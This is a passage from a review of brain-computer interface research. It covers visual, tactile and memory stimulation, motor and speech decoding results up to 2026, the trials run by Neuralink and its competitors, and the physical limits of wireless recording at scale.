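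Electrodes that penetrate the cortex need about a tenth of the current. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Surgeons implanted 96 such electrodes in her visual cortex and removed them six months later without complications. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of the 96 produced phosphenes. After training, she recognised letters such as I, L, C, V and O from patterns on several electrodes at once, and located objects with 100% accuracy.

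The experiment showed that simultaneous stimulation can convey a shape, but it had only one participant, and recognising a few simple letters is far from reading. A commentary published with the study warned that patterned stimulation often fails to produce the expected image, whichever type of electrode researchers use.

Later implants have more electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes two men with wireless implants of 400 and 512 electrodes. Researchers have used implants with up to 1,024 channels in monkeys, and the animals identified the direction of a moving pattern of phosphenes with 70–80% accuracy.

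### Why more electrodes may not sharpen the picture

Fine and Boynton built a computer model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Each neuron there has a receptive field, the patch of the scene it responds to. The model calculates which neurons a pulse excites, then adds up their receptive fields to predict what the person will see. Even a tiny electrode therefore can't produce a phosphene much smaller than the receptive fields of the neurons beneath it.

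In the model, a point *x* degrees from the centre of gaze maps to position 15 ln(*x* + 0.5) along the cortex, in millimetres, so one degree of the scene takes up about 15/(*x* + 0.5) millimetres of cortex. A typical receptive field has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.16 + 0.08*x* degrees. Multiplying this spread by the millimetres of cortex per degree gives a rough minimum useful spacing for an implant's electrodes, the distance that moves a phosphene by one receptive-field spread.

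| Distance from centre of gaze | Cortex per degree of scene | Receptive-field spread | Useful electrode spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30 mm | 0.16° | 4.8 mm |
| 2° | 6 mm | 0.32° | 1.9 mm |
| 10° | 1.4 mm | 0.96° | 1.4 mm |

The model implies that packing electrodes into the part of the cortex that handles the centre of gaze would not produce fine detail. Designers have hoped it would, because that area is very large. Two electrodes 1 millimetre apart there would produce phosphenes only a thirtieth of a degree apart, a fifth of their spread, so they would overlap almost completely. Fine and Boynton simulated three layouts, and the one with the fewest electrodes gave what they judged by eye to be the clearest image.

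In the simulations, using smaller electrodes to shrink the stimulated patch below a radius of about 0.5 millimetres did little to sharpen the phosphenes. Below about 0.25 millimetres, the phosphenes took on complicated shapes that would be harder to interpret.

Natural vision is much sharper than this because the brain gets fine detail from the pattern of activity across many neurons with different receptive fields. To produce one sharp point of light, an implant might have to stimulate hundreds or thousands of neurons, each by the right amount. More electrodes would help if they gave that control. Fine and Boynton accept that resolution would improve if a device could pick out the neurons with the smallest receptive fields.

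The model has done well against existing data. Its predictions of phosphene brightness and size correlated with patients' reports at about 0.77 to 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it covers only one visual area, ignores interactions between electrodes, and cannot represent learning by the user.

The evidence on whether patients can tell neighbouring electrodes apart is mixed. Fine and Boynton cite informal observations that patients see irregular phosphenes when stimulated through electrodes 0.4 to 1.85 millimetres apart, which fits their prediction that neighbouring electrodes are hard to distinguish. But the woman in the Fernández trial saw separate phosphenes from electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart. Informal observations and a single participant are too little evidence to settle the question. The model is a good reason to doubt that sharpness will rise in step with the number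 of electrodes, but it does not prove a permanent limit.

### Blindsight

Neuralink's planned visual implant, Blindsight, would send images wirelessly from a camera to electrodes in the visual cortex. Its stimulation chip has 1,680 channels, more than 17 times as many as the array in the Fernández trial. In IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'*, Musk promises "initially low resolution, but ultimately very high resolution", and possibly infrared and ultraviolet vision later. If Fine and Boynton are right, the extra channels will widen the view more than they sharpen it.

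No one has received the implant yet. In September 2024 the FDA named Blindsight a Breakthrough Device, which speeds up its review but doesn't permit a human trial or show that the device works. According to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, Musk said in March 2025 that the first person would receive it by the end of that year. In January 2026, Storyboard18 (2026) reported that Neuralink was still awaiting regulatory approval. On 3 December 2026 Musk again said the first implant would come "soon", and *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026), from the Romanian news site Realitatea, reported that nobody had tested it in people.

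Neuralink's only published results are from monkeys. Joseph O'Doherty, an engineer at the company, told a conference in June 2025 that one monkey looked towards the intended spot at least two-thirds of the time. This suggests the monkey saw something in roughly the right place, which human experiments had already achieved decades earlier. Musk also promises sight to people born blind, which is harder because their visual cortex developed without any input from the eyes.

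When human results arrive, researchers will have to separate artificial sight from natural sight. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who had been blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. Surgeons placed 100 electrodes in his visual cortex. Two days later, during the first stimulation sessions, he began to see people moving near him. He could later read large characters with the device switched off, and he kept some of this sight after surgeons removed the device. His vision stayed within the range that the World Health Organization classes as blindness.

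Nobody knows why he improved. Some optic nerve fibres had probably survived, since his left pupil still reacted faintly to light before the operation. Stimulation may have helped his brain use their signals, but with only one patient, the researchers cannot separate its effect from those of surgery and months of daily practice. If they had not tested him with the device off, they could have credited the implant with sight that came from his own eyes.

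### Touch

The sensory cortex contains a map of the body. Stimulating its hand area produces tingling, pressure or numbness that seems to come from a particular part of the hand, even in someone whose hand is paralysed. Stronger or more frequent pulses generally make the feeling more intense. The human studies that Hu and colleagues list have only one to three participants each, but some have run for years. In one group of three, the locations of the sensations remained stable over two to seven years.

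Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, studied a man with paralysed arms and legs who used a brain implant to pick up and move objects with a robotic arm. When sensors in the robotic hand triggered stimulation of his sensory cortex, his median trial time fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He was the only participant, but the study compared his own trials with and without touch, so differences between people cannot explain the improvement.

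Artificial touch can be improved by imitating the body's natural signals. When skin meets an object, its nerves fire a rapid burst and then settle to a lower rate while the pressure holds steady. Researchers copied this in three people by starting with strong stimulation and then reducing it. The participants could distinguish smaller differences in pressure than when the current rose in line with the force, and the touch felt more natural. In a study of two people, participants felt edges, curves and movement across the skin when researchers coordinated stimulation through several electrodes.

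But the feeling can fade in less than a minute under continuous stimulation, which is a serious problem for someone who needs to know they are still holding a cup.

Animals can also learn to use signals that do not imitate any natural sense. In the infrared experiment that Long cites, researchers connected an infrared detector to the touch cortex of six rats. The infrared signal set the rate of stimulation, up to 400 pulses a second. Over about 51 days the rats learned to find water using the stimulation, and they could still feel with their whiskers. In a later study, ten mice learned to navigate a small grid using stimulation that indicated the direction and distance of a target. In some such experiments, animals did better with vision and stimulation together than with vision alone.

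These results are encouraging for adding a new channel to the brain, because the device doesn't have to reproduce the brain's own code. The animal can learn a code that someone else chooses. However, each signal carried only one or two quantities, and its meaning came from training. Location also matters. In one monkey, stimulating the touch cortex worked as a cue, but stimulating the posterior parietal cortex, which is further back, did not, possibly because it produced no sensation the animal could distinguish.

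### Memory

Memory implants target the hippocampus and nearby regions, which help the brain store new experiences. Researchers usually test them in people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find where their seizures start.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues gave a small group of such patients a test in which they saw an image, waited, and then picked it out from several others. During the test, the researchers recorded spikes from two connected parts of the hippocampus. They built a model that used activity in one part to predict activity in the other when a patient successfully stored an image. On later trials, they stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at an image. Performance improved by 37% over baseline on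 this short-term test, and by 35% on a later test of whether patients recognised the images.

Follow-up work was less impressive. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested 14 people with epilepsy, using a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of patient-category combinations. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, and nearly all of them were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

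The effect of stimulation on memory seems to depend heavily on where and when the current arrives. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the side of the temporal lobe in 25 patients only when a decoder predicted that the person was about to fail to store a word. Recall improved by about 15%. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without timing the pulses to such predictions, and memory got worse.

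In all these studies, patients learned the words or images through their eyes and ears, and stimulation changed how well they stored them. Roeder and colleagues came closest to writing specific content, because their patterns differed by category. But a pattern for "animal" helped only with animal pictures the patient was looking at, and did not create a memory of an animal the patient had never seen.

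### Sending signals from brain to brain

Brain-to-brain experiments combine reading from one person with writing to another. Grau and colleagues (2014) sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" from India to France without surgery on either person. The sender imagined moving their hands or feet to indicate a 1 or a 0, and a scalp cap picked up the difference. In France, a magnetic pulse through the skull either did or did not make the receiver see a phosphene. Each message took 140 bits, including repeats to guard against errors, at roughly two bits a minute, so a four-letter word took more than an hour.

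In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang and colleagues connected people in groups of three to play a game similar to Tetris. Two senders could see where the block had to go, and each sent the receiver one bit to indicate whether to rotate it. Five groups made the right move about 81% of the time. In both experiments, everyone had agreed beforehand what the signal would mean. No thought passed between them in its original form, and it is unclear whether people's thoughts share a format that would allow this.

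### Has any implant raised a healthy person above normal?

None of these experiments gave a healthy person knowledge, skill or reasoning ability above the normal level, partly because almost nobody has tried. The people with implants were patients, and the healthy volunteers in the brain-to-brain studies exchanged single bits that they could have sent faster by speaking.

Improving memory is more plausible than loading new content into it, such as a language or a set of facts, because stimulation has already raised some patients' memory scores. But the gains in the 2024 study were concentrated in people with impaired memory, which is a reason to expect smaller gains from the same method in people whose memory works well. Loading new content would require the right changes across a very large number of connections between neurons, and has not been attempted in any study here.

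The rats with infrared detectors are the best evidence that an implant can give a healthy brain information it would not normally have. The rats took weeks to learn to use this information, and a person could get it without an implant by looking at an infrared camera.

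## Reading movement and speech from the brain

Implants read from the brain far better than they write to it. One man with ALS has used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours to talk to his family, send emails and keep a full-time job. The implant picks up the instructions his brain sends to the muscles of his mouth and hand, rather than his ideas.

### From an attempted movement to a cursor

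When a person with a paralysed hand tries to move it, electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, pick up spikes. Most decoders count how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold within a time bin, typically 10 to 50 milliseconds, without working out which cell produced each spike. With 256 electrodes, each bin gives 256 counts.

A linear decoder turns each list into a cursor movement:

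*v*ₜ = *a v*ₜ₋₁ + *W x*ₜ

*v*ₜ is the cursor's velocity in time bin *t*, with a horizontal and a vertical part, and *x*ₜ lists how far each electrode's spike count is above or below its usual level. *W* is a table with two weights per electrode, one for each direction. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, carries over some of the previous velocity so the cursor doesn't jitter. If an electrode with a rightward weight of 2 records three more spikes than usual, it adds 6 units to the cursor's rightward speed, while an electrode with a weight of −1 and four extra spikes subtracts 4.

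During calibration, the user tries to move towards targets on the screen, and the software finds the weights that best convert the recorded counts into movement towards those targets. A second decoder detects another attempted movement, such as squeezing the hand, and treats it as a click.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, replaced a linear decoder with a neural network, a program that learns more complicated relationships from examples. The network steered the cursor at least as well as the linear decoder and needed less calibration. Their participant, the man with ALS, used the cursor for about two hours a day. His electrodes are in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, but signals for hand movement also appear there.

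The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives a typical speed of 8 words a minute for people who type by picking letters one at a time with a cursor. A man who imagined writing each letter with a pen reached 18 words a minute, with 94% of characters correct before autocorrection. Decoding speech is more promising because people normally talk at about 160 words a minute.

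### From an attempted word to a sentence

A speech decoder starts with the same kind of counts but has to identify phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later systems have built on. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses recent brain activity to assign a probability to each of 39 English phonemes. It can also output a silence between words, or a "blank" when no new sound has begun.

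Training this network is awkward because nobody can hear when a person who has lost their speech attempts each sound. The researchers show the person a sentence and record the brain activity as they try to say it. The training method then adjusts the network to raise the total probability of all possible timings of the sentence's phonemes in the right order, so the researchers don't need to know when each sound occurred.

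Next comes a language model, a program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is in ordinary English. The decoder gives each candidate sentence a score:

score = (how well its sounds fit the brain signals) × (how likely it is as English)

It shows the candidate with the highest score and revises its guess as more sounds arrive. Willett and colleagues used a language model that was simple by current standards. It had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and scored them in sequences of three.

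The recordings also show that the decoder used signals for planned mouth movements and had no direct access to what the sentence meant. The researchers placed two electrode arrays in a region that controls the mouth and face, and two in part of Broca's area, which textbooks describe as a centre for producing speech. Signals from the first pair could be used to distinguish 50 attempted words with 94% accuracy, while those from the second pair carried almost no usable information. Sounds that need similar mouth movements also produced similar brain activity, years after the participant had lost intelligible speech.

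### How much the language model contributes

Suppose someone tries to say "my back hurts". P and B are easy to confuse because the lips close for both, and the network gives P a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Based on the brain signals alone, the screen would show "my pack hurts". But if the language model rates "my back hurts" as 100 times more likely, "pack" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "back" scores 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the decoder picks the right sentence.

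The numbers in this example are invented, but real decoders also rely on language models. The network in the Willett study got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If errors occur at random, the chance of getting all four phonemes right in a four-phoneme word is 0.803⁴, or about 42%, so about 58% of such words would contain a mistake. With the language model, only 23.8% of words were wrong. When the researchers reprocessed the same recordings with a better language model, the figure fell to 17.4%.

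A small vocabulary helps even more. When the participant used a vocabulary of only 50 words, the decoder got 9.1% of words wrong, although it made slightly more phoneme errors than before.

Later systems show how much accuracy is lost without this help. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, decoded letters with no separate language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. *iPhoneme* (2026) describes a decoder that misidentified only 7.9% of phonemes but still got 26.6% of words wrong, close to the 28% that the four-phoneme calculation predicts. Its language model covered sequences of sounds rather than words.

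Willett and colleagues argue that good performance is "not overly reliant on a language model", because their network often produced sensible phoneme sequences on its own. They are right that most of the information comes from the brain signals. But a user needs whole words, and small errors in the phonemes quickly lead to wrong words.

The language model that helps the decoder also steers its mistakes towards real English words, so a listener may not notice them. In the home study by Card and colleagues, the decoder once produced a request for "the premium waters for the anna doll", which the participant marked as incorrect. That mistake is obvious, but a wrong name or a missing "not" could pass for what he meant.

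### The main speech studies

In August 2023, two groups reported large advances. Willett and colleagues worked with a woman with ALS who attempted to speak at 62 words a minute, more than three times the speed of the handwriting system. Metzger and colleagues placed a sheet of 253 electrodes on the brain of a woman paralysed by a stroke. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), she mouthed sentences at a median of 78 words a minute, and the system produced text, a synthetic voice and a moving face on a screen. Both systems got roughly one word in four wrong, an error rate that Willett and colleagues judged too high for everyday use.

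The errors fell sharply a year later. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in the man with ALS. After half an hour of training data, the decoder recognised a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6% accuracy. On the second day, with another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it later settled at 97.5%. The 2023 systems each needed about 17 hours of data, collected over at least 13 days.

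More electrodes explain only part of this. Willett and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of electrodes multiplies the word error rate by about 0.57. Their participant had half as many electrodes in the speech area as the man, so doubling hers would lower her error rate from 23.8% to about 14%, still well above his 2.5%. He also spoke at half her speed, his electrodes covered more areas, and two further language models refined the output. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, or how much is due to differences between the two people.

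| Study | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman with ALS | 128 in the speech area, within the tissue | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Woman after a stroke | 253 on the brain's surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Man with ALS | 256 within the tissue | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
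| Card and colleagues, 2026, speaking aloud | The same man | The same 256 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | The same man | The same 256 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

All these error rates come from tests in which the person repeated sentences from a screen. For comparison, people reading a paragraph aloud get 1–2% of words wrong, and smartphone dictation gets about 5% wrong.

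The 2026 study's most important results came from the man's use of his implant outside such tests. A researcher had to be present whenever he used it until the trial's rules allowed his carers to connect it. His use then rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Setup took about 20 minutes, after which he could run the system for up to 19 hours without further help. Over nearly two years, he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed about 6 correct words a minute with a mouse that he steered with his head.

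Accuracy at home was lower than in the tests. He rated 53% of sentences as completely correct at the first attempt, corrected another 13% himself, and called 26% mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, 53% perfect sentences would mean roughly 94% of words were right. His strict marking may explain part of the difference, since he counted "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. He was also often tired, and for most of the period he used an older decoder.

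These results come from very few people, so the number of papers makes the evidence look broader than it is. The man with ALS took part in both Card studies and the 2025 voice study described below, and the *iPhoneme* decoder was built on his recordings. Willett and colleagues note that it is unclear how well the method would work in people with weaker facial muscles than their participant, or in brains with a different layout.

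### Decoding a voice instead of text

Text on a screen slows a conversation because others have to wait for the sentence to finish. In 2025, Wairagkar and colleagues had the decoder produce sound directly, without choosing words first. Cavuoto (2025) reports in *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* that the voice followed the man's attempts to speak after a fortieth of a second, about the same delay with which people hear themselves speak. He could stress a word, turn a statement into a question, interject, and sing simple melodies.

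Listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% of his natural speech. That is a large gain but much worse than the text decoder, because a system that produces speech instantly cannot use the rest of the sentence to correct a doubtful sound.

Littlejohn and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to the system used by the woman in the Metzger study. Their decoder generated speech in 80-millisecond steps while she was still silently trying to say the sentence, in a voice modelled on recordings from before her stroke. She reached about 47 words a minute with the 1,024-word vocabulary. The speech was slower than her text output, but the new decoder removed most of the wait before each reply.

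### Can a decoder pick up thoughts a person meant to keep private?

All these participants were trying to speak, which is tiring for someone with severe paralysis. Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use inner speech instead, by imagining the words without trying to move. They recorded from the motor cortex of four people with implants. Inner speech produced activity similar to that of attempted speech but weaker, and a decoder turned imagined sentences into text in real time. At best, it got 74% of words right from a 125,000-word vocabulary.

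A decoder that can read deliberate inner speech might also reveal words a person never intended to share. The researchers tested this with tasks that prompt people to talk to themselves, such as silently counting shapes of a certain colour or memorising a sequence of directions. Nobody had asked participants to use words, but the decoder could pick up some of the numbers and directions. When participants thought freely about open questions, it produced mostly nonsense.

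This is a real but narrow risk to privacy. The decoder identified words that people were rehearsing in their heads, in tasks with few possible answers. It did not identify memories, opinions or mental images, and it worked only in people who had electrodes in their brains and had spent hours training it. A better decoder might recover more, since the same cells carry both kinds of speech.

The study also tested two protections. Attempted speech contains a signal of the intention to move, and inner speech lacks this signal, so researchers can train a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to use inner speech, the decoder can stay locked until they imagine an unusual phrase. It recognised "chitty chitty bang bang" with more than 98% accuracy. Both methods work only if the people who run the software choose to use them. The home system in the 2026 study has a "privacy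 mode", which prevents the researchers from saving the data but does not stop the decoding.

### Who had an implant at the end of 2026

Neuralink has the largest trial programme of any company in this field. Its N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex, according to Business Today. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a compilation of the company's own announcements, lists 21 participants at the end of January 2026. By 25 November the company claimed more than 30. Seven took part in the British trial, a figure independently confirmed by NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

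Neuralink's performance figures also come from the company itself. It says several participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by matching ten letters to ten imagined fingers, and that its device has caused no serious adverse events. However, its first participant temporarily lost control of his cursor when electrode threads slipped out of his brain.

*Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, a Russian technology article, reports the company's most striking claim, that one participant reached a speech rate of 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in the first week. If the figure is accurate, he communicated about 50% faster than the man in the Card study did in silent tests, with somewhat more errors. But it describes one person in one week, and without the vocabulary or the test sentences nobody can compare it properly with the peer-reviewed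 results.

In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a trial in people with ALS. The company calls it the first "pivotal" trial of an implantable BCI in the United States, meaning one designed to provide the main evidence for approval. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will measure long-term safety and how well participants control digital devices in daily life. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) points out that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or for how long.

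Ten people received the first version of Synchron's blood-vessel implant. Six of them were in the American COMMAND trial, and Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that none had a device-related serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels within a year. Trials of a wireless second version began in spring 2026. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), relaying a Wired investigation, reports that Synchron then paused them because of a problem with the cable that carries signals from the implant. The company says it made the decision itself and found no safety problem.

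In June 2026, at the University of Michigan, Paradromics fitted its first long-term participant with a speech implant that records from individual neurons. Paradromics (2026) says this person now uses a synthetic voice, sends texts and makes phone calls, but has given no error rate. In October the FDA let the company recruit nationwide. Before that, participants had to live within four hours' drive of a trial site.

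In 2025, the FDA cleared only what BioWorld calls "a core part" of Precision Neuroscience's system, a thin sheet of electrodes for the brain's surface. Doctors may leave the sheet in place for no more than 30 days, so it cannot yet help someone who needs it to communicate for years.

China's NEO implant is already on sale. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 36 operations took place before approval, 32 of them in a trial at several hospitals, and that every patient's grip improved to some degree. A car accident had paralysed one patient, Dong Hui, from the neck down. Arora (2026), in *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, reports that he could write his name again almost a year after surgery. He had also spent months in rehabilitation, so the implant may not account for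 all of his improvement. NEO only needs to detect an attempt to grasp, which is far easier than decoding speech.

A second Chinese implant may follow. Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, reports that in July regulators accepted a device from the Shanghai company NeuroXess for faster review. The device is also meant to restore hand movement, using flexible electrodes that sit beneath the dura.

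### How close non-surgical devices come

Reports of mind-reading from outside the skull often compare different tasks. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at a company in the field, distinguishes three: choosing a sentence from a list, transcribing exact words and reconstructing the general meaning. All three can produce a convincing sentence, but only exact transcription does the same job as a speech implant.

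Lévy and colleagues (2025) report one of the strongest transcription results. They recorded 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. With help from a language model, their decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best volunteers. With an EEG cap, the error rate was 67%. Khanday and colleagues recorded from inside the brain and had a lower error rate than the MEG average, without a separate language model. Lévy's volunteers could also move their fingers normally, which paralysed people cannot, and MEG needs a large scanner in a shielded room.

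Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which changes too slowly to follow speech word by word, but it can recover the meaning. Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder for each of three people, who each spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories. The decoders could then paraphrase parts of new stories that the people heard or imagined. They failed when people deliberately thought about something else, and a decoder trained on one person did not work on another.

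EEG does better at simple movements. Cavuoto describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which volunteers moved individual fingers of a robotic hand by imagining the movement. The decoder identified the intended finger about 80% of the time with two fingers to choose from (50% by chance) and about 60% with three (33% by chance).

Even a weak signal can be useful if the device only has to detect that someone is trying to move. The IpsiHand, a headset that the FDA cleared in 2021, detects these attempts in people recovering from a stroke and opens or closes a brace on the weak hand. Kandu's *Randomized Controlled Trial Demonstrated Positive Outcomes for FDA-Cleared Brain-Computer Interface IpsiHand® System* (2026) reports the manufacturer's trial in 62 people. After 12 weeks, headset users had gained 6.0 points on a standard scale of arm function, compared with 1.5 for those who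 did ordinary exercises at home. The comparison group had no dummy device, so some of the benefit may come from the brace or from the motivation of using new equipment.

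## What limits how many nerve cells a device can reach

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each electrode picked up one neuron, the implant would record about one in every 84 million. A sample this small can still be enough to control a cursor or decode attempted speech, because neurons' activity is often correlated. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes a decoder that predicted monkeys' choices almost as well from one shared pattern of activity as from all the recorded neurons.

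Nobody knows how many neurons a device would need to record for more demanding uses. In *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (2025), Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues expect fine, coordinated movement and nuanced expression to require several orders of magnitude more neurons than today's devices record.

### Distance and displaced tissue

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain, which has about 75 million. They started with how quickly a spike fades:

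signal at distance *r* = signal beside the cell × *e*^(−*r*/28)

Here *r* is in micrometres. A spike right beside the electrode is at most about 100 times larger than the noise, so spikes disappear into the noise at a distance of 28 × ln(100), or about 130 micrometres. An electrode with a tenth of the noise would extend this range only to about 190 micrometres.

In mouse cortex, about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode, far too many for software to tell apart. Marblestone and colleagues put the theoretical limit at roughly 100 neurons per electrode. Kaszás and colleagues find that recent studies rarely get more than three, so in practice reaching more neurons means adding more electrodes.

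Each electrode needs a wire to the surface, and the wires take up room. Both papers assume that an implant can safely displace about 1% of the tissue, which Marblestone and colleagues call a first guess. Manufacturers can already make wires thin enough to stay within that limit, but inserting them into the brain is harder. A probe's stiffness falls with the fourth power of its diameter, so a probe half as thick is one-sixteenth as stiff. A probe thinner than about 5 micrometres buckles before it enters the cortex. If each probe had one electrode and each electrode recorded three neurons, the probes would have to be 0.6 micrometres thick to record every neuron.

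Surgeons can insert a thinner, flexible thread by attaching it to a stiff needle and then withdrawing the needle, but the needle itself does damage. Kaszás and colleagues compare devices by their "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded, which they estimate from the size of the probe and any insertion tool. The butcher number is about 270 to 290 for the rigid 96- and 128-electrode arrays used in people, and between 6 and 9 for Neuropixels, a much thinner silicon probe that researchers have used briefly during brain surgery.

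One of the densest recordings so far used 64 flexible threads with 1,024 electrodes in mouse cortex. It picked up 987 neurons within a cubic millimetre. Inserting the threads destroyed at least 4% of the tissue and about two neurons for each one recorded, yet the electrodes picked up only 5–10% of the active neurons there.

A rigid array destroys perhaps 20,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. That share is negligible, but the lost neurons are in the tissue the device is meant to read, so packing electrodes more tightly eventually destroys the cells they are supposed to record.

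### Heat, power and wireless data

Nearly all the power an implant uses turns into heat. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) takes 1 °C as the safe limit for long-term warming of brain tissue. For an implant of a few cubic centimetres, that limit allows about 70 milliwatts. Halving this power for safety leaves 35 milliwatts. About 10 can go to the wireless link, and the amplifiers, processors and other electronics share the remaining 25.

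The power a link needs is simple to work out:

power = bits sent per second × energy per bit

An N1-class implant produces about 200 million bits per second if each of its 1,024 channels takes 20,000 ten-bit measurements a second. Its Bluetooth link uses about 10 nanojoules per bit, so sending everything would take 2 watts, 200 times the link's 10-milliwatt share of the power. With 10 milliwatts, the link can send about 1 million bits per second.

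Neuralink once challenged the public to compress the data 200-fold without losing any of it. Later analysis, which Sen and colleagues cite, put the limit below tenfold, because much of the recording is random noise, which does not compress. The implant must therefore discard information before transmitting. This matters little to a decoder that needs only spike counts, but it loses details such as the shape of each spike, which can help identify the cell type.

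### From a thousand channels to a million

An implant that sends only a four-bit spike count for each channel every 20 milliseconds transmits 200 bits per second per channel, a thousandth of the raw data rate. The table scales this up, assuming 16 electrodes per thread, as in the N1, and today's 10 nanojoules per bit.

| | 1,024 channels | 1 million channels | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link power, raw data | 2 watts | 2,000 watts | 10 milliwatts |
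| Link power, spike counts only | 2 milliwatts | 2 watts | 10 milliwatts |
| Power available per channel for other electronics | 24 microwatts | 25 nanowatts | 25 milliwatts in total |
| Threads to insert | 64 | 62,500 | No agreed limit |
| Share of neurons reached, at one per channel | 1 in 84 million | 1 in 86,000 | |

The wireless link is the first limit a device reaches as channels are added. Raw data already exceeds it at 1,024 channels, and at a million channels, sending even the spike counts takes 200 times the power budget. Cutting the link's energy use 200-fold, to 50 picojoules per bit, would bring the counts within budget. Sen and colleagues report that implant links now in use need between 100 picojoules and 10 nanojoules per bit, so the most efficient use about twice that target.

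The next limit is heat from the other electronics, which would have to run on about a thousandth of the power now available per channel. Surgery is another limit, because inserting 62,500 threads would take more than 17 hours even at one thread per second. At the density of the mouse experiment, the threads would occupy about 1,000 cubic millimetres of cortex and destroy at least 4% of that tissue.

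Engineers have several ways to improve the link. A cable needs only about 0.1 picojoules per bit, but it has to pass through the skin, where many of the BrainGate participants' problems arose. *Advancing Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Hasanvand, Khaleghi and Beguet, 2026) proposes an implant that reflects a radio signal from outside the body instead of generating one, which moves most of the power use out of the head. *Neural Dust* (2013) proposes tiny separate sensors that receive power and return data by ultrasound. Safety limits allow up to 72 times as much ultrasound power as radio power, according to Marblestone and colleagues, though smaller sensors collect less of it.

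Sen and colleagues say recent demonstrations in the cortex have reached about 100 times today's usual rate of 1 million bits per second. The wireless link therefore looks like the easiest of these limits to raise, though faster radios would not reduce the damage from inserting electrodes.

### How quickly recordings have grown

Progress has been steady but slow. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) looks back at a 2011 survey by the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording. They examined 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years.

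Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives 5.2 years for electrode recordings since 1990. xcorr's blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted a curve in which the doubling time shrinks, and got a current value of 3.6 years. When Stevenson reran that analysis with different assumptions, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

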